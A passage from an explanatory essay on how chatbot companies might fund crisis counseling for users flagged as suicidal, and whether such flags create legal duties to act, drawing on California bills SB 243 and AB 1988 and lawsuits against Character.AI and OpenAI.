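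A company that has already paid for counselors has an incentive to send people to them. Once those counselors are all busy, the incentive weakens, because sending more people might mean buying a larger contract. The contract would also need to protect other 988 callers, who would wait longer if OpenAI's payment moved ChatGPT users to the front of a shared queue.

With **company-employed counselors**, the company would pay the cost directly and could connect users to a counselor without sending them to another service. It would also have reasons to flag fewer people, keep conversations short and hire too few staff. Small companies might not be able to run such a service, though several could share one. The American Innovators Network objected that SB 1119, another California chatbot bill, would impose disproportionate costs on startups, according to the California Assembly.

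**Public funding** gives everyone access, whichever chatbot they use, if any. It also makes referrals free for chatbot companies. Along with the threat of lawsuits, this encourages them to show a helpline whenever there is any doubt, while the public pays for the extra contacts. Public funding can also end quickly, as the closure of 988's service for LGBTQ+ youth showed.

A levy that paid crisis centers to reserve capacity would probably work best. The centers would receive the money before the calls came, and a company couldn't reduce its bill by failing to flag suicidal users. Each company's software would still need independent tests of how many alarming messages it missed and how many harmless ones it flagged. The audits that California removed from SB 243 could have provided those tests.

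### Whether a flag creates a duty to act

In American law, people generally have no duty to rescue a stranger, even one they know is in danger. Two exceptions could matter to chatbot companies. A special relationship, such as between therapist and patient, can create a duty to act. And someone who starts to help can be liable for doing it carelessly, especially if the attempt leaves the person worse off or leads others to rely on it.

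If a chatbot company promises to alert parents within about an hour and then leaves a serious flag unread for a day, a parent could argue that the family relied on that promise. The more clearly the company promises human help, the stronger this argument becomes. A company doesn't become a therapist just because users confide in its chatbot.

No court appears to have decided whether a chatbot company must act once a conversation is flagged, or once an employee reads the flag. The best-known ruling so far concerned product design. It came in a lawsuit against Character.AI and Google by the mother of a Florida teenager who died by suicide. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, explains that the federal court let product liability claims proceed if they targeted defects in the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. At that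 early stage, the court also declined to treat the chatbot's output as automatically protected speech.

The parties later settled, as Singer and Sheehan note, so the case won't produce a verdict on what the companies should have done. The Raine complaint more directly addresses what the company knew, because it relies on OpenAI's own flags.

Complying with the new state laws may not defeat such claims. The duties in SB 243 add to those under other laws. A company could show Ruth the required notice and still face a lawsuit alleging that it should have done more.

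This could discourage human review. If a reviewer reads Ruth's last message at 11:50 p.m. and decides not to alert her sister, the company has a record that an employee knew about the danger and chose not to act. Without reviewers, the company has only a classifier's score. A cautious lawyer might prefer to have no reviewers, especially since state laws require only a referral.

But a company that avoids review still faces legal risk. The Raine family is already using classifier scores as evidence, and New York requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts. A company that must collect the flags can't easily claim it didn't know about them. It would also have to explain why it never let anybody read the most serious ones.

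OpenAI's behavior suggests that lawsuits can lead to more human review. It introduced parental alerts with human reviewers a month after the Raines sued, and later extended them to adults who had named a trusted contact. Other companies may respond differently, and a small startup may be less willing to take the legal risk.

A law could reduce that risk by protecting companies whose reviewers follow a published protocol in good faith. The Assembly's summary of AB 1988 includes no such protection, but the bill's published policies and written reasons would help a court judge whether a reviewer had acted reasonably. The protection should cover honest mistakes about conversations that reviewers read promptly. If it also covered unopened flags, a company could hire two reviewers, leave flags unread for a week and still claim to have met its duty.
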